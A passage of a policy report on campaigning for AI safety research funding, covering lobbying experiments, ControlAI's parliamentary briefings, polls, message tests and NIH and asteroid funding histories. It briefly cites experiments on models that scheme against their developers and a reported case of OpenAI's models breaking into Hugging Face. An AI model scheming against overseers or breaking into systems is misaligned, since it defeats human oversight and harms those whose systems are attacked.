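Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, came closer to testing support for spending. They ran four experiments in two state legislatures, working with real lobbyists on real bills and budget items. In each, a lobbyist gave policy information to randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers looked for legislators' public support.

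| Experiment | What the lobbyist did | Measure of support | Control | Lobbied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, veterans' bills | Briefed legislators in person | Co-sponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 2016, two education budget items | Emailed a one-page report | Tweeting support | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 2017, same two items | Emailed and posted a report | Tweeting support | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 2018, student aid | Emailed economic forecasts | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% |

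Lobbying had no detectable effect in any of them. But in the first experiment, a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefing to a separate group, and 26.7% of that group's decisions were to co-sponsor. Part of the difference arose because the staff member had, by chance, drawn more popular bills. Adjusting for that reduced the effect to about 4 percentage points, still a substantial gain on a base of 16%. Camp and colleagues conclude that information can persuade legislators, but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist.

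The failures should be read cautiously for two reasons. Hardly any legislators tweeted about the education programmes, so tweets were a poor way to detect a small change of mind. The three education experiments also excluded party leaders, because the lobbyists were unwilling to leave contact with them to chance, and the last one excluded key committee leaders too. Leaders and committee chairs settle most budgets, so the experiments are better evidence about mass lobbying of ordinary members than about a well-prepared meeting with an appropriations chair.

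Other experiments suggest that the messenger and the setting both matter. Camp and colleagues describe one in which lobbying legislators' staff about an education budget item raised the legislators' public support for the item by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner. In another, phone calls from an interest group had no effect, while calls from constituents may have worked.

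Researchers can also become a regular source of advice to an office. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a programme that matches researchers with congressional offices based on what the offices want to know. In a pilot with ten offices, staff made 79 requests for evidence about children and young people. The programme's developers report that it increased the use of research in legislation in a later randomised trial in Congress. They have an interest in that result, but it is consistent with the staff member's success in the veterans experiment. A campaigner who wants money for CAISI may achieve more by helping a subcommittee's staff with their figures than by sending the same figures to every member.

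### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching British parliamentarians in the autumn of 2024. García Martínez, who led the work, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that ControlAI had given 140 first briefings by February 2026. Parliamentarians took part in 126 of them, and only their staff took part in the other 14. About 42% of the briefings were for MPs, 35% for members of the House of Lords, and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

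ControlAI asked each of them to sign a public statement. The statement cites the experts and company leaders who have warned of extinction and describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. It calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems but does not mention research or money.

By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians ControlAI had met had signed in support of its campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports that a year later the share was about 48.5%, excluding people who already supported the campaign before their meeting. It gives a total of 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. They include a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose. About three full-time staff did the parliamentary work.

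#### The script and the lessons

García Martínez (2025) describes her briefings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She starts by handing over the 2023 declaration on extinction risk and letting the parliamentarian read the names. She explains who the leading scientists are and points out that the heads of the AI companies signed too. If she opened by claiming that AI could kill everyone, she would have to prove it herself, as a stranger from a campaign group. If the parliamentarian suspects the companies of hype, she replies that independent scientists agree, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

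She then explains why the experts are worried. Engineers do not write an AI model's abilities line by line, so AI is "grown, not built", and even its makers understand little of what happens inside. As evidence, she cites Apollo Research's experiments on models that scheme against their developers, and newspaper coverage of those experiments. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before anyone uses them. After this, she asks for a signature.

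Some of her lessons would apply to almost any campaign:

- Write to people without an introduction, and keep following up. Nobody got angry about the reminders, and some parliamentarians thanked her for them.
- Assume no knowledge. She estimates that 80–85% of those she met in the first months had only a slight familiarity with AI, and an MP's few staff have little time to read about it.
- Explain early what the listener can do. One parliamentarian interrupted to say that he or she could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do.
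- Give everyone the same message, whatever their party.
- Decide which parts of a proposal are essential and be ready to give up the others.

She also advises campaigners not to water down a central message because of a few discouraging comments. Parliamentary staff told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", and they were wrong. But ControlAI did not try a milder statement on a similar group, so its success doesn't show whether the word attracted signatures or put some people off.

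Recruitment sped up over time. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and the next thirty or forty came steadily, meeting by meeting. After that, signatories began to introduce their colleagues. Mass emails were much less effective. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures, although they may also have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

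#### What happened in Parliament

Besides signatures, the campaign led to two debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI advised on the text. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti also credits the group's work with prompting a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament.

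In September Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI. The bill would prohibit superintelligence and restrict its "precursors", the resources developers could use to build it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). It also rejected an emergency "kill switch". Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would make little progress without the government's backing.

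#### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of the 125 would have taken a similar position anyway. People who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation. News about sexual deepfakes and the speed of AI progress also made the subject harder to avoid, and García Martínez accepts that both helped. The rise from one in three to almost one in two could be due to a better script, the reassurance of seeing colleagues' names, or worse news about AI.

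The article by lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Its writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. ControlAI won over 93 members of the two Houses of Parliament in sixteen months, or about 70 a year, while Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won over about 45 a year. But only around half of ControlAI's 93 are MPs. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months. Counting only MPs, it recruited more than twice as fast as ControlAI, though it had a much more familiar cause and a sympathetic press.

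ControlAI could get better evidence cheaply. It could list 200 parliamentarians it has never met, brief a random half this spring and brief the others in autumn. Between the two rounds, it could email the statement to all 200 and compare how many in each half signed it, asked questions in Parliament or wrote to ministers.

#### Did any signatory move money?

There is no sign that ControlAI's briefings led to research funding. Its published results include debates, hearings, an amendment and a bill, but no budget decision. Most of its supporters are backbenchers or peers, who have little say over the Treasury, and the campaign did not ask them to seek research money. Pressure in Parliament may have made ministers keener to be seen acting on AI before the October Budget, and a minister who has just refused a ban might well find it easier to increase AISI's budget. Any such effect would be indirect,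 and ControlAI was not aiming for it.

The briefings do show that a few people can get parliamentarians to take a public position on an unfamiliar and alarming subject. A funding campaign could use the same method to ask for something else, such as a letter to the chancellor supporting a particular line in DSIT's bid. It would need to reach ministers and officials as well as backbenchers before the bid was final.

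### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which closed in 2025 after about two years, also relied on meetings, but in Washington. It wanted Congress to require licences for advanced AI, with independent audits and emergency powers, and pressed for smaller measures such as whistleblower protections. Its team held 406 meetings with congressional staff and organised eight briefings, which reached more than 150 of them. Three offices accepted its changes to draft bills. One change would have made safety officials financially independent.

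CAIP closed because it ran out of funds. A former employee blamed both CAIP and its potential donors, while conceding that nobody really knew how much the group had achieved. CAIP hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and could not agree on a strategy, and two members of its founding team left early. Donors expected too much of advocacy groups, partly because they feared that a clumsy one would turn AI safety into a partisan issue. They also employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists, so research proposals had a more sympathetic audience. After talking to people who knew the donors, the former employee gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes.

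Others suspected that large donors with ties to AI companies, such as Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, did not want to pay for pressure on those companies. The former employee doubted that profit played a part. Moskovitz's foundation made a large grant to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it cannot have objected to all lobbying. That supports the view that donors had doubts about CAIP specifically. But the suspicion could still be right, because requests for more CAISI funding cost AI companies nothing, whereas CAIP's licences could have delayed their products.

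CAIP's closure is better evidence about raising money for advocacy than about whether its meetings changed minds. ControlAI had an advantage in fundraising because donors could count its growing list of signatures. They had no similar measure of progress for CAIP's several hundred private conversations with congressional staff, even if some of those were more useful than a signature.

### Lobbying by industry and by safety groups

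Safety groups have far fewer lobbyists than the companies. According to lgonza's analysis of official records, British ministers had at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025, and about one with ControlAI. A fairer comparison would include other outside groups. At DSIT, the ministry responsible for AISI, Google and DeepMind alone had 37 such meetings, while charities, universities and everyone else outside the industry had 28 in total. The records leave out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers, where the difference may be greater.

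In the United States, Amazon employed 126 federal lobbyists in 2024, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, according to figures that García Martínez quotes. Many of these 299 lobbyists must have worked mainly on tax, competition or government contracts. ControlAI, with the equivalent of just over one full-time person briefing Congress, met 18 members and the staff of more than 90 offices in about nine months.

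Spending is harder to compare. The former CAIP employee guessed that donors spent about $20 million a year on direct advocacy for AI safety, or 2.5% of their giving to the field, but thought the share could be between 1% and 15%. The guess is probably out of date, since Anthropic alone gave Public First Action at least $20 million in 2026. By comparison, Camp and colleagues note that American companies, unions and interest groups spend more than $3 billion a year on professional lobbyists to influence Congress on all subjects.

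The imbalance probably hurts campaigns for regulation more than it hurts campaigns for research money. Companies have reason to fight a licensing law, but several have supported CAISI's funding. Safety groups seeking that money need only persuade some of the 299 lobbyists to treat CAISI as a priority, though that may be nearly as hard as defeating them all.

### More advocates or more research?

People who want more advocacy point to how little time politicians have. CAIP's executive director estimated that a congressional staff member can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. In early 2025 he met a member of Congress who did not know that researchers cannot simply inspect a language model to learn how it works. García Martínez makes a similar argument about Britain, where she says hardly anyone in an MP's office has time to look for technical papers. She thinks advocacy urgently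 needs more money. CAIP's director estimated that American AI policy had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed.

Donors who prefer research worry that a weak advocacy campaign can do more harm than a weak paper, which only wastes money. The campaign can set one party against the whole subject or help to pass a bad law that Congress will not revisit for decades. These donors can also point out that advocates need specific policies to propose. The former CAIP employee admitted that most research on governing AI was still several steps away from a policy that a legislator could put into a bill.

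For research funding, that last point matters more than the ratio of researchers to advocates. A member of an appropriations committee needs to know how much money to provide, to which agency and for what. Jay Obernolte already wanted a larger CAISI in 2026 but had no firm estimate of its costs, so an analyst who could estimate them could have helped him more than another briefing on AI risk. In a parliament where most members know almost nothing about AI, briefings on the risk should come first, because members are unlikely to read a costed proposal for a problem they have never heard of.

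Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* after the Paris summit of early 2025, where JD Vance had dismissed AI safety. She recommends three kinds of work, ideally all at once, for when politicians have heard the arguments and lost interest. Some people should keep making the case for safety, to officials or to the public. Others should look for proposals that reduce the risks of AI and also serve a goal the government already has. A third group should prepare policies for when an incident or a new government revives interest.

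Her examples of proposals with two purposes include government teams that track what AI can do, preparation for AI emergencies, and technologies such as faster vaccine development. She insists that the second benefit must be real, and warns against passing off a safety policy as something else. García Martínez is just as firm about honesty but puts extinction at the centre of every briefing. The Schiff experiment gives some support to both approaches, since legislators in 2021 responded equally well to an email about competition and one about ethics, though neither mentioned extinction.

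Proposals that serve both AI safety and another purpose are easier to fund, but the money can end up going to the other purpose. In Britain's 2026 package, biosecurity received more than AISI did. Whittlestone might not object, because vaccines also protect people from pathogens designed with AI. Campaigners who want funding for alignment research would do better to ask for it by name.

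## What the public supports and which messages change minds

Campaigners often tell legislators that voters are worried about AI. They can cite many polls when they want rules for AI companies but very few when they want money for research, because pollsters seem never to have asked the public directly whether the government should spend more on AI safety research.

### Polls about money

The closest poll question is in the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), an online poll of 1,228 Americans in January 2025. The institute is an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation of AI. Its pollsters described NIST as "strapped for federal funding" and said that a new foundation "could accept private sector and philanthropic funding" to support the agency. They then asked, "Do you support or oppose creating this independent foundation?" 43% supported it, 18% opposed it and 39% were not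 sure.

These answers are weak evidence about support for public spending. Respondents were told that federal money was short but were offered private money as the remedy, so someone who wanted Congress to pay could reasonably have chosen any of the three answers.

The same poll asked about authorizing the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The pollsters found 56% support for authorizing the institute when they described its mission, and 47% support for a bill that would also set up test facilities, prizes and shared datasets. Neither question gave a cost or mentioned appropriations. About a third or more of respondents were unsure each time, probably because they had never heard of the institute. In a February 2026 survey by the philanthropic foundation Minderoo (2026), only 9% of Australians knew of their country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan.

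Support can fall sharply when a question mentions public money. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 people for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found that 61.2% supported research involving AI, but only 46.5% supported federal funding for it. The university's alumni research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute funded the survey. The questions covered AI research of every kind, and safety research might do better with people who fear AI. It might do worse if the question named something the money would otherwise pay for, such as cancer research.

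Research!America's *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science* (2026) describes a January 2026 Zogby Analytics poll of 1,007 adults. Respondents favoured more federal money for science, a result in which Research!America had an interest because it campaigns for science funding. The poll also found that 49% saw AI more as a risk than as an improvement to their lives, up from 33% in 2020. Together, these results don't show that the public wants to fund AI safety research, because people who like science and worry about AI may still want the money to go to medicine.

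### Polls about rules

Support for regulation is much higher and varies little between pollsters. Gallup, working with the think tank SCSP, found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred speed. In June 2026, Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults about several possible rules for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), and 89% supported "Requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing". The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

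Mentioning a downside reduces support for AI rules less than it reduced support for research funding. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026), a survey of 1,741 registered voters, most preferred the rules even if they might make America lose its lead over China. That downside was national, though, and the question didn't ask voters to consider higher taxes or a smaller budget for something else.

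*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested public preferences in seven countries with a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented policies whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. People in all seven countries preferred safety to innovation. On average, they also preferred government authority to private authority and international rules to national ones. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made a clear difference to whether someone wanted AI regulated.

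Campaigners can use these results to make a limited case for funding. Verasight found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before companies release them, and 80% support for letting the federal government block a risky one. Both would require government testers, but respondents weren't told that the companies wouldn't pay for them, and may have assumed they would.

### Support and priority

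Most American voters support reducing AI risk, but they consider many other issues more important. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Early in 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) compared the importance of 39 issues to American voters, and AI came 29th. It had risen more than any other issue, but from a low starting point.

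*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 74% of voters predicted that AI would become a more important political issue. Until it does, legislators can ignore the public's view of AI at little risk, because few people will change their vote over it.

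### What the exit polls measured

In the congressional elections of November 2026, AI looked like a priority for the first time. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* splits this into 23% who answered "crucial" and 33% who answered "major", but describes the question as being about data centres only. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters.

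Combining AI and data centres in one question makes the answers hard to interpret, because people who object to a noisy data centre near home and people who fear losing control of AI would both have answered yes.

Other issues mattered more to voters than AI and data centres. In an AP poll of about 80,000 voters (2026), most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. AP's *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than half called government corruption "crucial" to their vote. In the NBC poll, less than half that share said the same of AI and data centres, though the comparison is rough because the two polls had different samples and questions. A pre-election Marquette poll in Wisconsin had a similar result. Voters there strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy,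 according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

#### Safety, electricity or jobs

The best evidence on people's reasons for opposing data centres comes from a survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026), by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 65% opposed a data centre in their community. The survey also asked people to explain why in their own words.

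| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Worse quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Distrust of AI was the only category that could have included concerns about safety. One person in that group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, but others may simply have disliked the companies. Between 13% and 20% of opponents cited distrust of AI, depending on whether the percentages refer to everyone or only to opponents. Fewer people mentioned utility bills than the election campaign might suggest, though some complaints about quality of life also referred to energy.

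Jobs are missing from the list but may still have influenced the vote. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* links opposition to data centres with the cost of living and with fear that AI will take jobs. People may talk about water and noise when asked about a nearby data centre, then think about jobs when asked about AI.

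The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 voters, reported in *The AI Safety Majority*, offers some evidence that rules for AI mattered too. 57% wanted to ban a local data centre if it would operate without AI-specific rules, but only 38% wanted a ban when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. The safeguards covered worker protection as well as extreme risks and security, so the 19-point difference cannot be attributed to safety alone.

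Together, these polls suggest that safety was a minor reason for the vote against data centres, though a larger share of voters may have had it in mind when judging AI in general. Legislators can respond to most of the other reasons without funding any safety research. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill, introduced in September, that includes protections for electricity customers near data centres.

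### Extinction and present harms

Some critics say extinction warnings distract people from harm AI already causes, such as biased decisions and sexual deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

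Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would all read alike. Participants then rated what AI could do and, in the later experiments, also how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

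Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

Reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The result most favourable to the critics was in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, found no such fall. Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than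 an existential catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of one reading and reported no follow-up, so we don't know whether the quarter-point rise lasted a week. Months of news coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it.

The experiments also studied individuals, not institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open whether extinction narratives influence funding and regulators' attention. A ministry can't spend the same money on two problems, even if the public worries about both. British ministers ruled out work on bias at AISI in 2025 regardless of whether the public still worried about it.

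### Jobs

The largest recent experiment on job losses shows that a message can change opinions without making people more willing to act. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and showed some of them an invented political statement about AI and automation. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. A third version combined the two.

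Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how much each of the other groups differed from that figure, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |

A rise of 6.7 points is large for three paragraphs of text. But the statements did not mobilise people. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign a petition, and reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered that share by about 3 points. Across the whole survey, only about 3% followed a link to Change.org and signed. Battiston and colleagues measured all this during or just after the survey, so their experiment does not show how long the change in opinion lasted.

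They also asked which policies people preferred. The choices covered taxes on robots, limits on big technology companies, redistribution, education and tax credits, but not safety research. Someone who becomes more worried about jobs may well want retraining or higher unemployment benefits. If a campaigner raises concern about AI by warning of job losses, a finance minister can address that concern without funding alignment research.

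Another experiment was less successful at changing people's minds. In March 2024, researchers told randomly chosen Americans that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group received no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes the participants' beliefs as "stubborn", even when the date was only two years away. The results may differ because Battiston's pessimistic politician offered to act on the problem, whereas a date alone gave people nothing to support.

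### What advocates found when they tested messages

Advocates have tested a wider range of themes than academics have. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

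Messages about jobs came first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six.

This method ranks messages against one another, but it cannot show whether any of them changed a reader's mind. The highest-ranked message might only repeat what people already believed. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people dismiss warnings of extinction because they defend themselves against reminders of death. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't fit this argument well, since reading such warnings made people take the danger slightly more seriously.

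In both studies, people cared more about present harms than about extinction. The advocates' focus groups help explain the petition results on jobs. Participants cared deeply about employment but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. No comparable independent experiment supports the high ranking of messages about children. The evidence for messages about national security is also weak, since it consists mostly of polls and this ranking.

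#### An incident makes the danger plausible

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about loss of control of AI on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first round, in late July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence of catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

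For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They began to treat a future catastrophe as a real possibility. The most effective script started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the attack, and finally discussed catastrophe and government action.

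That order is consistent with the finding that present harms worry people most. ControlAI's script uses the reverse order, starting with extinction, but British parliamentarians may give more weight to expert warnings than American focus groups do.

Engagious did not assign people at random to the two scripts, and it changed more than the story about the Hugging Face attack. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, as could different participants or another few weeks of news. An experiment that varied only the Hugging Face story would show cheaply whether that story made a difference.

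All the government measures in the script were regulatory, except perhaps a proposal for the Department of Energy to test AI systems for risks. Even participants who did not believe in catastrophic risk supported the measures. Conservatives liked specific measures more than "more regulation" in general, which they associated with bureaucracy. A request for a testing laboratory might appeal to them because it is also specific, but Engagious did not give them a price.

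British advocates have found a different theme that crosses party lines. *UK Compass* tested different ways of presenting AI regulation, and only the promise to rein in the power of technology billionaires appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. This message supports a law or a levy better than a research grant, although it could help a campaigner who wants researchers to be independent of AI companies.

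### From opinions to money

None of these AI studies measured an effect on a government budget. To affect one, a message that raised support for safety research by several points would also have to reach enough voters, stay in their minds and matter to the few people who write a spending bill.

Research on climate change suggests that it is easier to change people's opinions than to get them to give money. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Most of the messages shifted attitudes, concern and support for policies by 1 to 4 percentage points, with similar effects on Democrats and Republicans. But no message reliably increased the real money participants gave to an environmental cause.

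Giving away one's own money is harder than approving of public spending, so messages about public funding for AI research might work better than appeals for donations. Researchers could test this by showing people a message, asking them to divide a fixed science budget between AI safety, medicine and other fields, and asking again a month later.

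## Earlier campaigns for research money: disease, asteroids and genome ethics

A campaign for research money can take decades, whereas an experiment on messages lasts minutes. AI safety is too young to have a record of such long campaigns, but medical research, asteroid detection, disaster preparedness and genetics each have one. In each field, researchers or auditors have examined what happened before the funding came.

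### Disease groups and medical research

Since the 1980s, patients' groups have pressed Congress to have the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, spend more of its budget on particular diseases. About 400 large non-profits were doing this in the early 1990s, and more than 1,000 were by 2003.

Sociologist Rachel Kahn Best's *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012) covers 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012) lists her data as NIH and Defense Department spending on each disease, deaths from it, the tax records of non-profits that worked on it, and the hearings at which its advocates testified. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* reports that, on average, each $1,000 of lobbying was associated with another $25,000 of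 research money the following year.

Best compared grants with lobbying from the year before, so the grants could not have caused that lobbying. But a promising discovery might bring a patients' group more donations to spend on lobbying one year and scientists more grants the next. A group might also lobby hardest when it already expects an increase. The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013) quotes the science writer Virginia Hughes, who warned that nobody could separate cause from effect in these figures.

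The 25-to-1 ratio would be a poor guide to AI safety even if it were causal. The former employee of the Center for AI Policy guessed that donors spend about $20 million a year on direct advocacy. At that ratio, their spending would bring in $500 million a year, or 50 times what Congress lets CAISI spend. Much of that advocacy was for regulation, but even a tenth of it would bring in $50 million, five times CAISI's limit.

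Best's findings on how advocates changed the argument are more useful. AIDS came to receive more research money than any other disease after activists protested against the government's weak response to it. Advocates for other diseases then complained that their diseases were getting fewer "dollars per death", and politicians pressed NIH to match its spending more closely to death rates. NIH officials preferred to base it on the science. Lung and liver cancer, which people associate with smoking and drinking, got smaller funding increases than expected from their death rates and lobbying. Pancreatic cancer had few advocates because its patients often die too soon to campaign.

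The new measure gave advocates a good complaint but did not make spending follow need. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (2011) found that funding matched disease burden no better than it had ten years earlier, and that AIDS, breast cancer and diabetes still received more than expected. Because NIH had a limited budget, money won for one disease may also have left less for others, as the Los Angeles Times (2012) noted. But the budget was growing quickly in the years Best studied, so funding for diseases without a lobby may have grown more slowly rather than shrunk.

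#### From lobbying to grants

In *Can private money buy public science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) examined how lobbying might lead to research grants. They studied 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 and the disclosed lobbying of 52 groups. Lobbyists might persuade appropriators to use the report accompanying a spending bill to urge NIH to study a particular disease. NIH might then award more grants for research on that disease.

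When lobbying on a disease doubled, appropriators mentioned the disease roughly 30% more often the following year. More mentions were followed by more money for grants where NIH had invited proposals on a chosen subject. For projects that scientists had thought of themselves, the link with mentions was less than a third as strong and could have been due to chance. The invited grants make up less than a third of NIH's grants, but they average $2.1 million each, compared with $1 million for scientists' own projects. Once Hegde and Sampat had accounted for mentions, they found no further link between lobbying and grants.

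This is better evidence of cause than Best's ratio because Hegde and Sampat compared each disease with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between diseases, such as how common they are and whether they have a rich charity. They also allowed for changes in deaths, scientific publications and earlier grants. The scientists' own projects provide a further check, because a breakthrough would probably have raised both types of grant. Hegde and Sampat also tested whether funding led to lobbying. Diseases with more NIH money one year had slightly more lobbying the next, but that link shrank by almost half when they allowed for changes common to all diseases. Still, nobody assigned the lobbying at random, and a group may have lobbied when it knew a committee was sympathetic.

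Lobbying had a modest overall effect, amounting to 3–15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*. Lobbying was also more likely to be associated with a change in funding where the science was promising. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* therefore suggests that lobbyists may be giving politicians useful information, not only distorting their choices.

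AI safety campaigners can use the same route, and to some extent already do, since Congress sets CAISI's limit and tasks in similar wording. A line urging the National Science Foundation to invite proposals on alignment would copy the method that worked for rare diseases. But the campaigners have no equivalent of the child with muscular dystrophy whom a senator can meet, because the people a future AI disaster might kill do not know who they are. Pancreatic cancer is the closest parallel, and it did badly at attracting research money.

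### Asteroids: a target and an explosion

Asteroid researchers had no patients either, but they could count the objects they were looking for. In 1994 a House committee asked NASA to catalogue the asteroids and comets more than a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. NASA set up a programme office in 1998, and its Spaceguard survey aimed to find 90% of these objects within ten years. Ground-based telescopes could do this work for a few million dollars a year. *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing* reports that 95% had been found by 2013.

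In 2005 Congress set the much harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no extra money. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* noted that the administration had not asked for any either. The table uses yearly figures from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019).

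| Fiscal year | Requested | Received | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | $3.7 million | The 2005 target is in force |
| 2011 | $20.8 million | $7.8 million | The White House wants astronauts to visit an asteroid |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | $20.4 million | Congress provides the increase a year late |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | $40.5 million | NASA plans to move an asteroid near the Moon for astronauts |
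| 2015 | $40 million | $40 million | First request prepared after the Chelyabinsk explosion |
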